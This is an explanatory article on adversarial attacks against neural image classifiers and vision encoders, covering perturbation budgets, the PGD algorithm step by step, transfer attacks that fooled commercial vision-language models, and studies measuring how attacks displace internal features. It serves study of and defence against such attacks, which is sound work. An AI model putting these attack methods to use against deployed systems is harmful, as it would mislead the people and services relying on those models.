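# How adversarial attacks distort a neural network's internal features, and the case for a robust encoder

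## What are an encoder, a feature and an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the standard example, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the colours of the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the network labels the picture a gibbon. Speech recognisers and spam filters have the same weakness, but most of the research concerns images (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*).

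Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. One of their figures shows ordinary photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after imperceptible changes. Random noise is far less harmful. The networks still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while adversarial changes around a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

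### One image through a network

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. ResNet-18, a small and widely used image classifier, passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as setting negative results to zero. The results become the next layer's inputs. These layers reduce the panda photograph to 512 numbers. A last layer turns those into 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The category with the highest score is the prediction.

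The numbers that a layer outputs for a given input are that layer's features, also called its representation. The part of the network that turns the image into the 512 features is the encoder, written g, and the part that turns those features into scores is the head, written h. The whole classifier is then

f(x) = h(g(x)).

One could split ResNet-18 into an encoder and a head after any layer, and the outputs of the earlier layers are its intermediate features. The split usually comes just before the last layer because that leaves a simple linear head. The head stores one list of weights per class, and the score for class c is the weighted sum w_c · g(x), sometimes plus a constant, where g(x) is the list of features. ResNet-18's head has 1,000 lists of 512 weights each. Because the head receives only the features, two images with identical features get identical scores, however different they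 look to a person.

Here, a feature is one of the numbers a layer outputs, whether or not anyone can say what it stands for. Research on the inner workings of networks also uses "feature" to mean a concept, such as "is in French", that a network represents as a direction in the space of these numbers.

### How small a change

An adversarial attack adds a change δ, called a perturbation, to an original image x. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give the usual definition in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. By this definition, x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is no larger than a limit ε (epsilon) and the network predicts a different class for x + δ than for x. In a targeted attack, the predicted class must also be one the attacker chose beforehand. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Its meaning depends on how the size of δ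 is measured, and most of the literature uses one of two measures, or norms.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. All the numbers may change at once, so long as none changes by more than ε.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. An attacker may spend an L2 budget on a few large changes or on a great many tiny ones.

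A common L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each red, green and blue value by at most 8 steps, about 3 percent of the full range. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

Budgets in different norms aren't interchangeable, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. If all 150,528 values of the panda image change by the full 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 12. An L2 budget of 3, spread evenly over the same image, would change each value by only about 2/255, but it would also allow an attacker to change one pixel to any color.

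The budget is a rough stand-in for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can far exceed the budget, even though people would see the same picture. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted the L-infinity limit as a natural starting point and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later work.

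### Writing the attack as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a loss small. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the scores get worse; in the usual version it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. With y for the correct class and t for a class of the attacker's choosing, the two standard objectives are

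untargeted: maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ of size at most ε

targeted: minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over all δ of size at most ε.

Both objectives depend on the output scores, so these are label attacks. A feature attack replaces L with a distance between feature vectors. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce it. Fixing the budget ε and optimizing the loss within it has since become more common, partly because it allows a fair comparison of two networks under the same ε.

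The workhorse for solving these problems is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an untargeted attack with an L-infinity budget it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which gives, for every colour value in the image, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
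4. Keep only the sign of each entry. Raise by a fixed step α every value whose gradient is positive, and lower by α every value whose gradient is negative.
5. Project: if any value has strayed more than ε from the original, move it back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

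xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ).

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, both in units of 1/255, the red value of 120 from the earlier example can rise no higher than 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, 127 and then 129. The projection returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The attack updates the other 150,527 values in the same way at the same time. A targeted attack uses the loss for class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. For an L2 budget, the attacker takes a step of fixed length along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the budget.

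Step 4 ignores the size of the gradient because the L-infinity norm limits how far each value can move, regardless of how many others move. To a first approximation, the best step therefore moves every value by the full α in whichever direction helps the attack. With a single step of size ε and no random start, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). More rounds make the attack stronger. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, ran 50 steps of size ε/4 from five different starts.

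PGD may not find the worst allowed perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget and gradient steps can only climb the nearest one. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is evidence about typical cases, and every run could still have missed a rare, much higher peak. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on a network's accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation.

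The limit can be very loose when a defence makes gradients uninformative. Wiyatno and colleagues report that several defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference failed shortly after the acceptance decisions. The adversarial examples still existed, and the defences had only made them harder to find with gradient steps.

### What the attacker knows

Step 3 of PGD requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, as with a commercial service.

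An attacker who lacks the target's weights can use a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then submitting it to the target. This works because different networks share many of their weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer on handwritten digits. Examples built against a network with two layers of 200 units also made a smaller network, with two layers of 100, misclassify 20.3 percent of them, while random noise of greater size caused the smaller network no errors. Examples built against the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6 percent of the time, so attacks don't always transfer equally well in both directions. Transfer attacks now also work on large commercial systems. In *Beyond Random Starts* (2026), Shahgir, Khan and colleagues used public encoders as surrogates and made GPT-6.1 Sol describe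 one picture as another in 37 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 72 percent and Gemini 4 Argon in 51 percent.

The main defence is adversarial training, which generates new attacks on the training images at every step, usually with PGD, and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss, where the worst case for each image is the attack that maximises the loss.

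### One encoder, many uses

The encoder and head described so far belong to one network with one task, but today they often come from different people. A laboratory trains a large encoder once, on a huge collection of images, and releases the weights. Others then add their own heads, or much larger systems, on top of it to perform other tasks, called downstream tasks. Two families of encoder appear often in research on feature attacks.

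In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step turns the images and texts in a batch of pairs into feature vectors of the same length, then adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of true pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not. DINOv2 learns from images alone, without text or labels. For instance, it is trained to produce matching features for different crops of the same photograph. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe its successor in *DINOv3*. The new model follows the same approach with up to 7 billion parameters and is intended to serve many tasks as a single frozen encoder, meaning one whose weights stay exactly as released.

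The simplest way to reuse such an encoder is a linear probe. One runs labelled images through the frozen encoder, stores the features, and trains only a linear head on them. This takes little compute and also tests how much information the features contain. The same frozen encoder can serve several heads at once. *Dithering Defense* (2026), for example, uses a single small DINOv2 model for classification, outlining objects, estimating depth and finding similar images.

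CLIP can also classify images without any training on the new task, which is called zero-shot classification. For each candidate class, one writes a short text such as "A photo of a panda." and passes it through the text encoder. The image goes through the image encoder, and the prediction is the class whose text vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector. As Radford and colleagues observe, the text vectors serve as the weight lists w_c of a linear head, but they come from a text encoder rather than from training on labelled examples. The best CLIP model reached 76.2 percent on ImageNet this way, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

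The third use is inside a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts pictures. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and outputs a feature vector for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 256 vectors. A small network, often called a projector, converts these vectors into the language model's input format for words, and the language model then processes picture and text as one sequence. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open model, connects a CLIP encoder to a language model this way. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2, a later relative of CLIP from Google, and according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its projector merges each block of four neighbouring vectors into one.

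SigLIP 2 is probably the encoder to have in mind for 2026. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 encoders with each of three small language models and ranked the 210 pairings. Versions of SigLIP 2 took the first eleven places. OpenAI's original CLIP ranked 25th at best, which is respectable for a model from 2021. Attack research still relies heavily on CLIP and DINOv2, so its results often concern encoders a generation older than those in new products.

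Some new systems have no separate encoder. Most models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contain a frozen vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter version feeds image patches into the language model through little more than one large matrix. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared such designs using the same amount of compute and found that models without any dedicated vision component did worse at answering questions about images. An encoder trained from scratch along with the language model did as well as a pretrained one, and the recent Kimi K3 trains its encoder this way. The split into g and h still fits most systems that process images. For an encoder-free model, we have to choose a layer and call everything before it the encoder.

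## Must an attack that changes the prediction also change the features?

Yes, if the head's weights stay the same and equal features always give equal outputs. The head receives only the features, so if the panda photograph and its altered copy have the same 512 features, both get the label "panda". An attack that changes the label to "gibbon" must therefore change at least one of those 512 numbers.

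An attack that changes the prediction must also change the features, whether the head is a linear layer, a deep network, or a language model that has a fixed prompt and always picks the most probable next word. This is true whatever the attacker's objective, because even a label attack can only reach the output scores through the features. But features can change while the prediction stays the same.

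This argument proves only that the change is greater than zero. For a linear head, we can also calculate its minimum size.

### The least displacement for a linear head

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved two theorems about linear heads. The first limits how much an attack can raise the loss. The second, Theorem 2, concerns the prediction. Let y be the class that the network predicts for the clean image, rightly or wrongly, and let W_y be the head's list of weights for that class. The prediction cannot change as long as

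‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (f(x)_y − f(x)_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

The left side is the feature displacement, the straight-line distance between the clean and the attacked features. The right side is the margin of class y over a rival class j, divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight lists.

The proof takes a few lines. Write d for the change in the features and m_j for the margin over class j.

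1. Before the attack, m_j = (W_y − W_j) · g(x), plus a constant if the head has one.
2. After the attack, the margin is m_j + (W_y − W_j) · d. The constant is the same before and after, so it plays no part in the change.
3. Class j catches up only if (W_y − W_j) · d is −m_j or lower.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger in absolute value than the product of their lengths. So (W_y − W_j) · d cannot be lower than −‖W_y − W_j‖ ‖d‖.
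5. Class j can therefore catch up only if ‖d‖ is at least m_j / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

The theorem's bound is the smallest of these values over all rival classes. Any successful attack must move the features by at least this much. A targeted attack must move them by at least the value for its chosen class, which may be much larger. If the displacement exactly equals the bound, the scores of the original class and a rival can tie, and the label then depends on how the software breaks ties.

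The bound depends on both the margin and ‖W_y − W_j‖. Multiplying all the head's weights by ten makes both ten times larger, so the required displacement doesn't change. In CLIP's zero-shot classifier, each class's weights are a text vector of length 1. Suppose the text vectors for two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so their difference has length of about 0.63, and an image scores 0.30 for one class and 0.25 for the other. The margin is 0.05, and the least displacement is 0.05 / 0.63, or about 0.08. CLIP also scales image vectors to length 1, so this is about 8 percent of the image vector's length.

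*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that for a linear classifier the formula also gives the exact distance to the nearest decision boundary, and that the shortest path there is along W_j − W_y. DeepFool is an attack on images that treats the network as linear around the current image, takes this shortest step, and repeats. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 percent, because the steps often end on the boundary instead of crossing it. A linear head on top of an encoder needs no approximation, so some feature vector at exactly the minimum distance produces a tie between two classes.

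An attacker may be unable to produce that feature vector, because the attacker controls only the pixels and perturbations within the budget may not move the features in that direction. As Nern and colleagues point out, the condition is therefore sufficient for a stable prediction but not necessary. An image can violate it and still keep its label under every allowed perturbation.

### A two-dimensional example

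For example, suppose a head with two features and two classes has weights W_y = (3, 4) and W_j = (0, 0), and an image has features g(x) = (2, −1). Class y scores 3·2 + 4·(−1) = 2 and class j scores 0, so the margin is 2. Since W_y − W_j has length 5, the smallest feature displacement that closes the margin is 2/5 = 0.4, about 18 percent of the feature vector's length of 2.24.

| Change to the features | Size of the change | New features | Score of class y | Prediction |
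|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (2, −1) | 2 | y |
| (−0.24, −0.32) | 0.4 | (1.76, −1.32) | 0 | tie |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (1.7, −1.4) | −0.5 | j |
| (4, −3) | 5 | (6, −4) | 2 | y |
| (3, 4) | 5 | (5, 3) | 27 | y |

A displacement of 0.5 in the right direction is enough to flip the label. Adding (4, −3) moves the features ten times as far, by more than twice their original length, but leaves both scores unchanged. Adding (3, 4) moves them just as far and makes the label harder to flip.

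The easiest rival to reach may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a third class with weights (−3, −5) would have a score of −1, below that of class j, and class y would lead it by 3. But its weights differ from W_y by (6, 9), a vector about 10.8 long, so a displacement of 0.28 is enough to reach a tie.

### Large displacements with no effect

Direction matters much more when there are more features. In 512 dimensions, a random displacement typically has only about 4 percent of its length along any chosen direction. Random noise in the features would therefore need to be about 23 times as large as a displacement aimed straight at the decision boundary to reach it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) accordingly states its condition for a changed prediction in terms of movement towards the boundary.

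Moving the features in some directions changes none of the scores. A ten-class head on 512 features has ten weight lists, which span at most ten dimensions, so movement in the other 502 doesn't affect them. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) makes this split for language models that choose among four answers, where at most 4 dimensions affect the choice, out of 2,047 to 4,095 depending on the model. But ResNet-18's own head has 1,000 weight lists, which can span all 512 dimensions, so nearly every displacement changes some score, though not necessarily which one is highest.

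Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can run backwards, from output to image. It outputs as many numbers as the image contains, uses the first 1,000 as ImageNet class scores and leaves the rest unused. Its accuracy was close to that of ResNet-18. They combined the scores of one image with the unused numbers of a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. These changes are much too large to count as adversarial perturbations in the usual sense, so the experiment doesn't show what an attacker could do within a perturbation budget. It does mean that a large feature displacement, by itself, is poor evidence that the prediction is likely to change.

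### Extending the bound to earlier layers

An attack that changes the prediction must also change the features at any layer through which all the information passes, because if those features stayed the same, everything after them would too. To calculate the smallest feature change that could alter the prediction, one needs to know how much the later layers can magnify a difference.

The Lipschitz constant of a function, L, is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. Let u be the features at an earlier layer, u′ the same features after the attack, and L the constant of the layers between there and the encoder's output. The encoder's features then move by at most L‖u′ − u‖, so a changed prediction requires

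‖u′ − u‖ ≥ (1/L) · min over j ≠ y of (f(x)_y − f(x)_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

In the two-dimensional example, intermediate layers with L = 10 would reduce the requirement from 0.4 to 0.04.

The theorem of Nern and colleagues doesn't cover non-linear heads, but a similar bound does. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows that in any classifier, the vector of scores must move by at least the margin divided by √2 for the label to flip. The smallest change that can flip a label lowers the winning score by half the margin and raises the rival's by half, which moves the vector by exactly that distance. This follows from arithmetic alone, so checking that real flips obey the bound doesn't test it. If L now stands for the Lipschitz constant of all the layers from u to the scores, u must move by at least margin / (L√2). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras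 and colleagues, 2026) presents this formula for the image itself, where it gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the label.

A useful L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid upper limit, but Brau and colleagues note that it is typically far too pessimistic. Suppose one layer multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave the features unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 100 as L would make the bound a hundred times too low. Standard attention layers, which combine information from different image patches in encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, have no finite constant.

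A local constant avoids part of the problem. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) considers only how fast the difference between two scores can change within a ball around the input. In its experiments, the local limits were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, which makes the guaranteed distance correspondingly larger. But the guarantee can't extend beyond the ball, and the computation needed grows quickly as layers are added. For a large encoder, we can often say only that an early layer's features must change by some amount.

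### Where the argument stops

An attack could change the prediction without changing a layer's output if the network has a route around that layer. ResNets consist of blocks that compute y_i = f_i(y_{i−1}) + y_{i−1}, where the second term is a skip connection that carries the block's input past the branch f_i. An attack could leave the output of f_i unchanged and pass entirely through the skip connection. The sum y_i would have to change, but someone who measured only the branch would miss it. Many of these branches matter little individually. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted one block at a time from a trained 110-layer residual network, and in most cases its performance barely changed. Deleting any layer of VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Similarly, if a vision-language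 model receives 256 patch vectors, an attack that changes its prediction must change at least one of them but could leave their average unchanged.

If the head is random, the prediction can change even when the features don't. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised classifier as one that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and then draws the answer from it. If a head gives "panda" a probability of 90 percent and "gibbon" 10 percent, two runs on identical features will give different answers 18 percent of the time. So with a random head, only a change in the probabilities implies a change in the features. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) lists defences that add randomness to the input, to the outputs of hidden layers or to the classifier's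 weights. In the first two cases, the features can vary from run to run without any attack.

Even an ordinary head can give slightly different scores for the same input, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time and rounding then changes the total. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, ran a linear classifier 1,000 times on an identical input for which the score should have been exactly 0. The results varied by up to about a billionth in either direction, enough to flip the label. They could push such inputs towards a chosen label at least 82.7 percent of the time by running other calculations on the same processor. This attack changes the prediction without changing the features, but it only works on inputs that lie almost exactly on the decision boundary.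 Lower numerical precision widens the range of vulnerable inputs.

An attacker with access to the head doesn't need to change the features either. In the two-dimensional example, changing W_y from (3, 4) to (3, 7) lowers the score of class y from 2 to −1, so the prediction changes to class j. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) studies the smallest changes of this kind to a network's weights. With CLIP, rewriting the class descriptions has the same effect, because the text vectors are the head's weights. In a chatbot, the user's text goes to the language model without passing through the image encoder, so a malicious instruction in that text can change the answer without changing the image features.

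The argument doesn't establish how badly attacks on the image damage the features. The required displacement may be a small fraction of the feature vector's length, and in a network with 512 features it may be spread across so many of them that no single one changes much. Crossing a decision boundary also doesn't mean that the features now represent something else. The attacked panda could land just on the gibbon side of the boundary and still have features closer to those of other pandas than to those of any gibbon. Researchers have to measure whether real attacks stop there or move the features much further.

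## How far do the features move in a successful attack?

A strong attack on an ordinary network usually moves the final features well past the decision boundary, and in some experiments almost to the average features of another class. The displacement starts small and tends to grow through the layers. Adversarial training reduces the displacement. The results depend partly on how researchers measure the change.

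### Four measures and their blind spots

The relative distance is the length of the change in the features divided by the length of the clean features: ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖, where x′ is the attacked image. It works at any layer but ignores the direction of the change. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

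The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how both measures can mislead. The relative distance is 0.22 for the change that flips the label, (−0.3, −0.4), and 2.24 for the harmless change, (4, −3), so it ranks them in the wrong order. The cosine similarities, 0.975 and 0.992, are in the right order, but both are so close to 1 that they suggest almost no change.

Both measures also need a baseline. In a layer that sets negative results to zero, no two images can have a cosine similarity below 0, and unrelated images may score well above it. A similarity of 0.6 between clean and attacked features is hard to interpret without knowing the similarity between two unrelated images, or between a clean image and the same image with random noise as large as the attack.

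Another approach is to average the features of each class and find which average is nearest to the attacked image's features. This relates the movement to the classes, but it requires labels and misses any movement that doesn't change which average is nearest.

Representation-similarity indices compare whole collections of images. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let each row of a matrix H hold the clean features of one image, minus the average over all images, and let H′ hold the attacked features in the same form. Linear CKA is then

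‖HᵀH′‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖H′ᵀH′‖),

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, CKA doesn't change if all the features rotate together or grow by the same factor. A low value therefore means that the relations between images have changed, which cosine similarities of single images can't establish.

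A high CKA value is weaker evidence. Suppose every panda has features v, every gibbon has features −v, and an attack swaps the two. Every prediction is now wrong, but CKA is exactly 1, because the swap is a rotation and rotations don't affect CKA. CKA can also miss small-scale properties of the features, according to *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022). Other similarity indices have limits too. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared different networks and found that several indices rose as the networks became more robust, even though their predictions disagreed more.

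### An experiment with denoisers

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tried to protect the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 by cleaning each image before classification. They trained a second neural network, a denoiser, on 210,000 attacked images to reproduce the clean originals pixel by pixel. On test images attacked with a budget of 16/255, the denoiser reduced the average pixel difference between the attacked and clean versions from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4 percent to 13.8 percent. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much noise (0.0360), yet accuracy reached 36.7 percent. It also blurred clean images enough to lower accuracy on them by 18 points.

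To find out why, Liao and colleagues calculated the relative distance at each layer l,

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖,

where f_l(x) is the layer's output and the norm is the sum of absolute values. They averaged it over 30 adversarial images and used images with Gaussian noise as a baseline. After pixel denoising, the displacement was small in the first layers but grew from layer to layer. At the top it was far larger than the displacement from random noise and close to that of the original attack.

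They then trained denoisers of the same design to match the classifier's outputs on the clean image. One matched the features of the last convolutional layer, and another matched the class scores.

| What the denoiser learned to match | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, budget 4/255 | Accuracy, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| last convolutional features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
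| class scores | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

The score-matching denoiser left more pixel noise than the attack had added, but the displacement at the final layer fell almost to the level random noise causes, and the classifier labelled most of the images correctly. So the displacement in the late layers can explain the errors, but the total amount of noise in the image can't. This is better evidence about cause than a correlation between displacement and errors, because the experiment changed the displacement and then measured the accuracy.

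The feature-matching denoiser did nearly as well as the score-matching one. Its result is more informative, because class scores determine the prediction, so success from matching them would prove little by itself. The score-matching denoiser also worked on a different classifier, a ResNet, where it reached 71.7 percent at the larger budget, compared with 72.9 percent for a denoiser trained for that ResNet.

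A version of the defence came first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. But the main tests used attacks designed without taking the denoiser into account. Liao and colleagues called these white-box attacks because the attacker knew the classifier, but conceded in a footnote that the proper name was "oblivious attacks".

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, treated the denoiser and the classifier as a single network and ran ordinary PGD through both. With a budget of 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0 percent, and their targeted attacks succeeded every time. They argued that security against oblivious attacks is useless in practice, because any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence. Their result doesn't invalidate the layer measurements, which were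 made on a fixed set of attacked images.

### Towards another class

Relative distance doesn't show where the features end up. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) investigated this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They made ten attacked copies of each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, each targeting one of the ten classes with the lowest average probability for that image. The networks labelled at most 0.32 percent of the copies correctly.

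For the features of the last convolutional layer, they calculated two ratios of average distances:

r₁ = (attacked image to real images of its own class) / (real images of that class to one another)

r₂ = (attacked image to real images of the target class) / (real images of the original class to those of the target class).

If an attack left the features among those of the image's own class, both ratios would be about 1.

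| Network | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ after adversarial training | r₂ after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In the ordinary ResNet-18, attacked images were 34 percent farther from their own class than its members typically are from one another, and 24 percent closer to the target class than images of the original class normally are. These percentages have different baselines, so they don't establish that the attacked images were closer to the target class than to their own. On average, they were closer to the target class only if images from the two classes lie less than 1.76 times as far apart as images from the same class.

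Individual features changed too. One feature in VGG-16 was high for real photographs of bird heads. Among attacked images, it was high for various objects that the network mislabelled as birds and no longer high for actual birds. But the attacked images still differed somewhat from real images of their new class. Dong and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the features of each class and measured how unusual each image was for the class the network predicted. A randomly chosen attacked image was more unusual than a randomly chosen real one 82 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the network.

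Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that the features moved more completely. They trained a VGG network and a version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. At that stage, networks show neural collapse, in which the features of all the training images in a class shrink towards a single point and the points for different classes lie equally far apart. Targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 moved the training images' features almost exactly to the target class's point.

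In this arrangement, the decision boundary between two classes lies halfway between their points, so an attack that ends on the target's point has moved the features about twice as far as needed to change the label. With ten classes, the distance between two points is about 1.5 times the distance from a point to the centre of all the features.

The attack's objective doesn't stop it at the boundary, because the loss for the target class keeps falling on the other side. An attack like DeepFool, which stops just past the boundary, should move the features much less. How far the features move and how much of the original content survives therefore depend on the attacker's objective as well as the network. Neural collapse is also an extreme case. The features of ImageNet validation images in one class are much more spread out, which may be why Dong and colleagues found only a partial move.

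Two studies of CLIP suggest that features are less stable after an attack has moved them. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), neither Gaussian noise with a budget of 4/255 nor filtering out fine detail changed the features of clean images much. The same filtering abruptly changed the features of attacked images, even when the attack's budget was only 1/255. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) added random noise to clean and attacked images from eight datasets. Weak noise moved the attacked features slightly less than the clean ones, but strong noise moved them much more.

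### Gradual growth or a few large jumps

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko et al., 2025) followed 500 attacked images through ViT-B, a 12-layer vision transformer. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 use the same type of network. The study compared the clean and attacked versions of the class token, a vector that collects information from all the patches and goes to the head. Their cosine similarity stayed high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8 and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11, while similarity to the target image rose.

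The vectors for individual patches changed in a similar way. In the first layers, 80 to 100 percent of them had a similarity above 0.8. The sums after skip connections stayed more similar than the outputs of the branches, even late in the network. But this was a targeted feature attack, optimized to match the final features of another image. A sharp change in the last layers is partly a result of that objective, so the experiment can't show in which layers label attacks distort the features.

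*SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) measured attacks on the answers of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. Attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced its accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 48.6 to 14.9 percent. The gap between clean and attacked patch vectors grew from layer to layer through the image encoder and persisted in the language model. The gap therefore also grows across layers when the attack's objective doesn't include the features.

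They then shifted the attacked images by three pixels, wrapping pixels that left one edge around to the opposite one. The vectors became more similar to the clean ones, and accuracy recovered substantially. A shift of 14 pixels, the width of one patch, helped much less. Both shifts move pixels without changing their values, so the amount of noise stayed the same, but it displaced the vectors less when it was out of line with the patches. As in the denoiser experiment, the total amount of noise poorly predicted its effect.

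Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, provide the most direct test of whether the growth is concentrated. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each stage k of a network, they divided the squared distance between clean and attacked features by the number of features to get d_k. The growth factor for the next step is then roughly

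A_k = d_{k+1} / d_k.

They also calculated these factors for three harmless changes: random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They set the upper limit for each step at the average growth under harmless changes plus three standard deviations. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5 percent of attacked images and 3.6 percent of harmlessly altered ones. Among attacked images, the rate was 99.9 percent for PGD but only about 76 percent for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin between classes as its objective.

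On average, the largest growth factor made up 70 percent of the sum of all the factors. Growth factors multiply, so this isn't the share of the displacement that arose in one step. For example, factors of 8, 2, 2 and 2 multiply to 64, or six doublings. The factor of 8 is 57 percent of the sum but accounts for only three of those doublings. A layer that outputs larger numbers also gets a larger factor, because d_k isn't relative to the length of the features. The 70 percent figure doesn't correct for this, unlike the comparison with harmless changes.

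The largest jump also occurred in different places:

- On CIFAR-10, it was most often the step from the encoder's output to the class scores, which belongs to the head.
- In the ResNets on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it was most often between the third and fourth groups of blocks.
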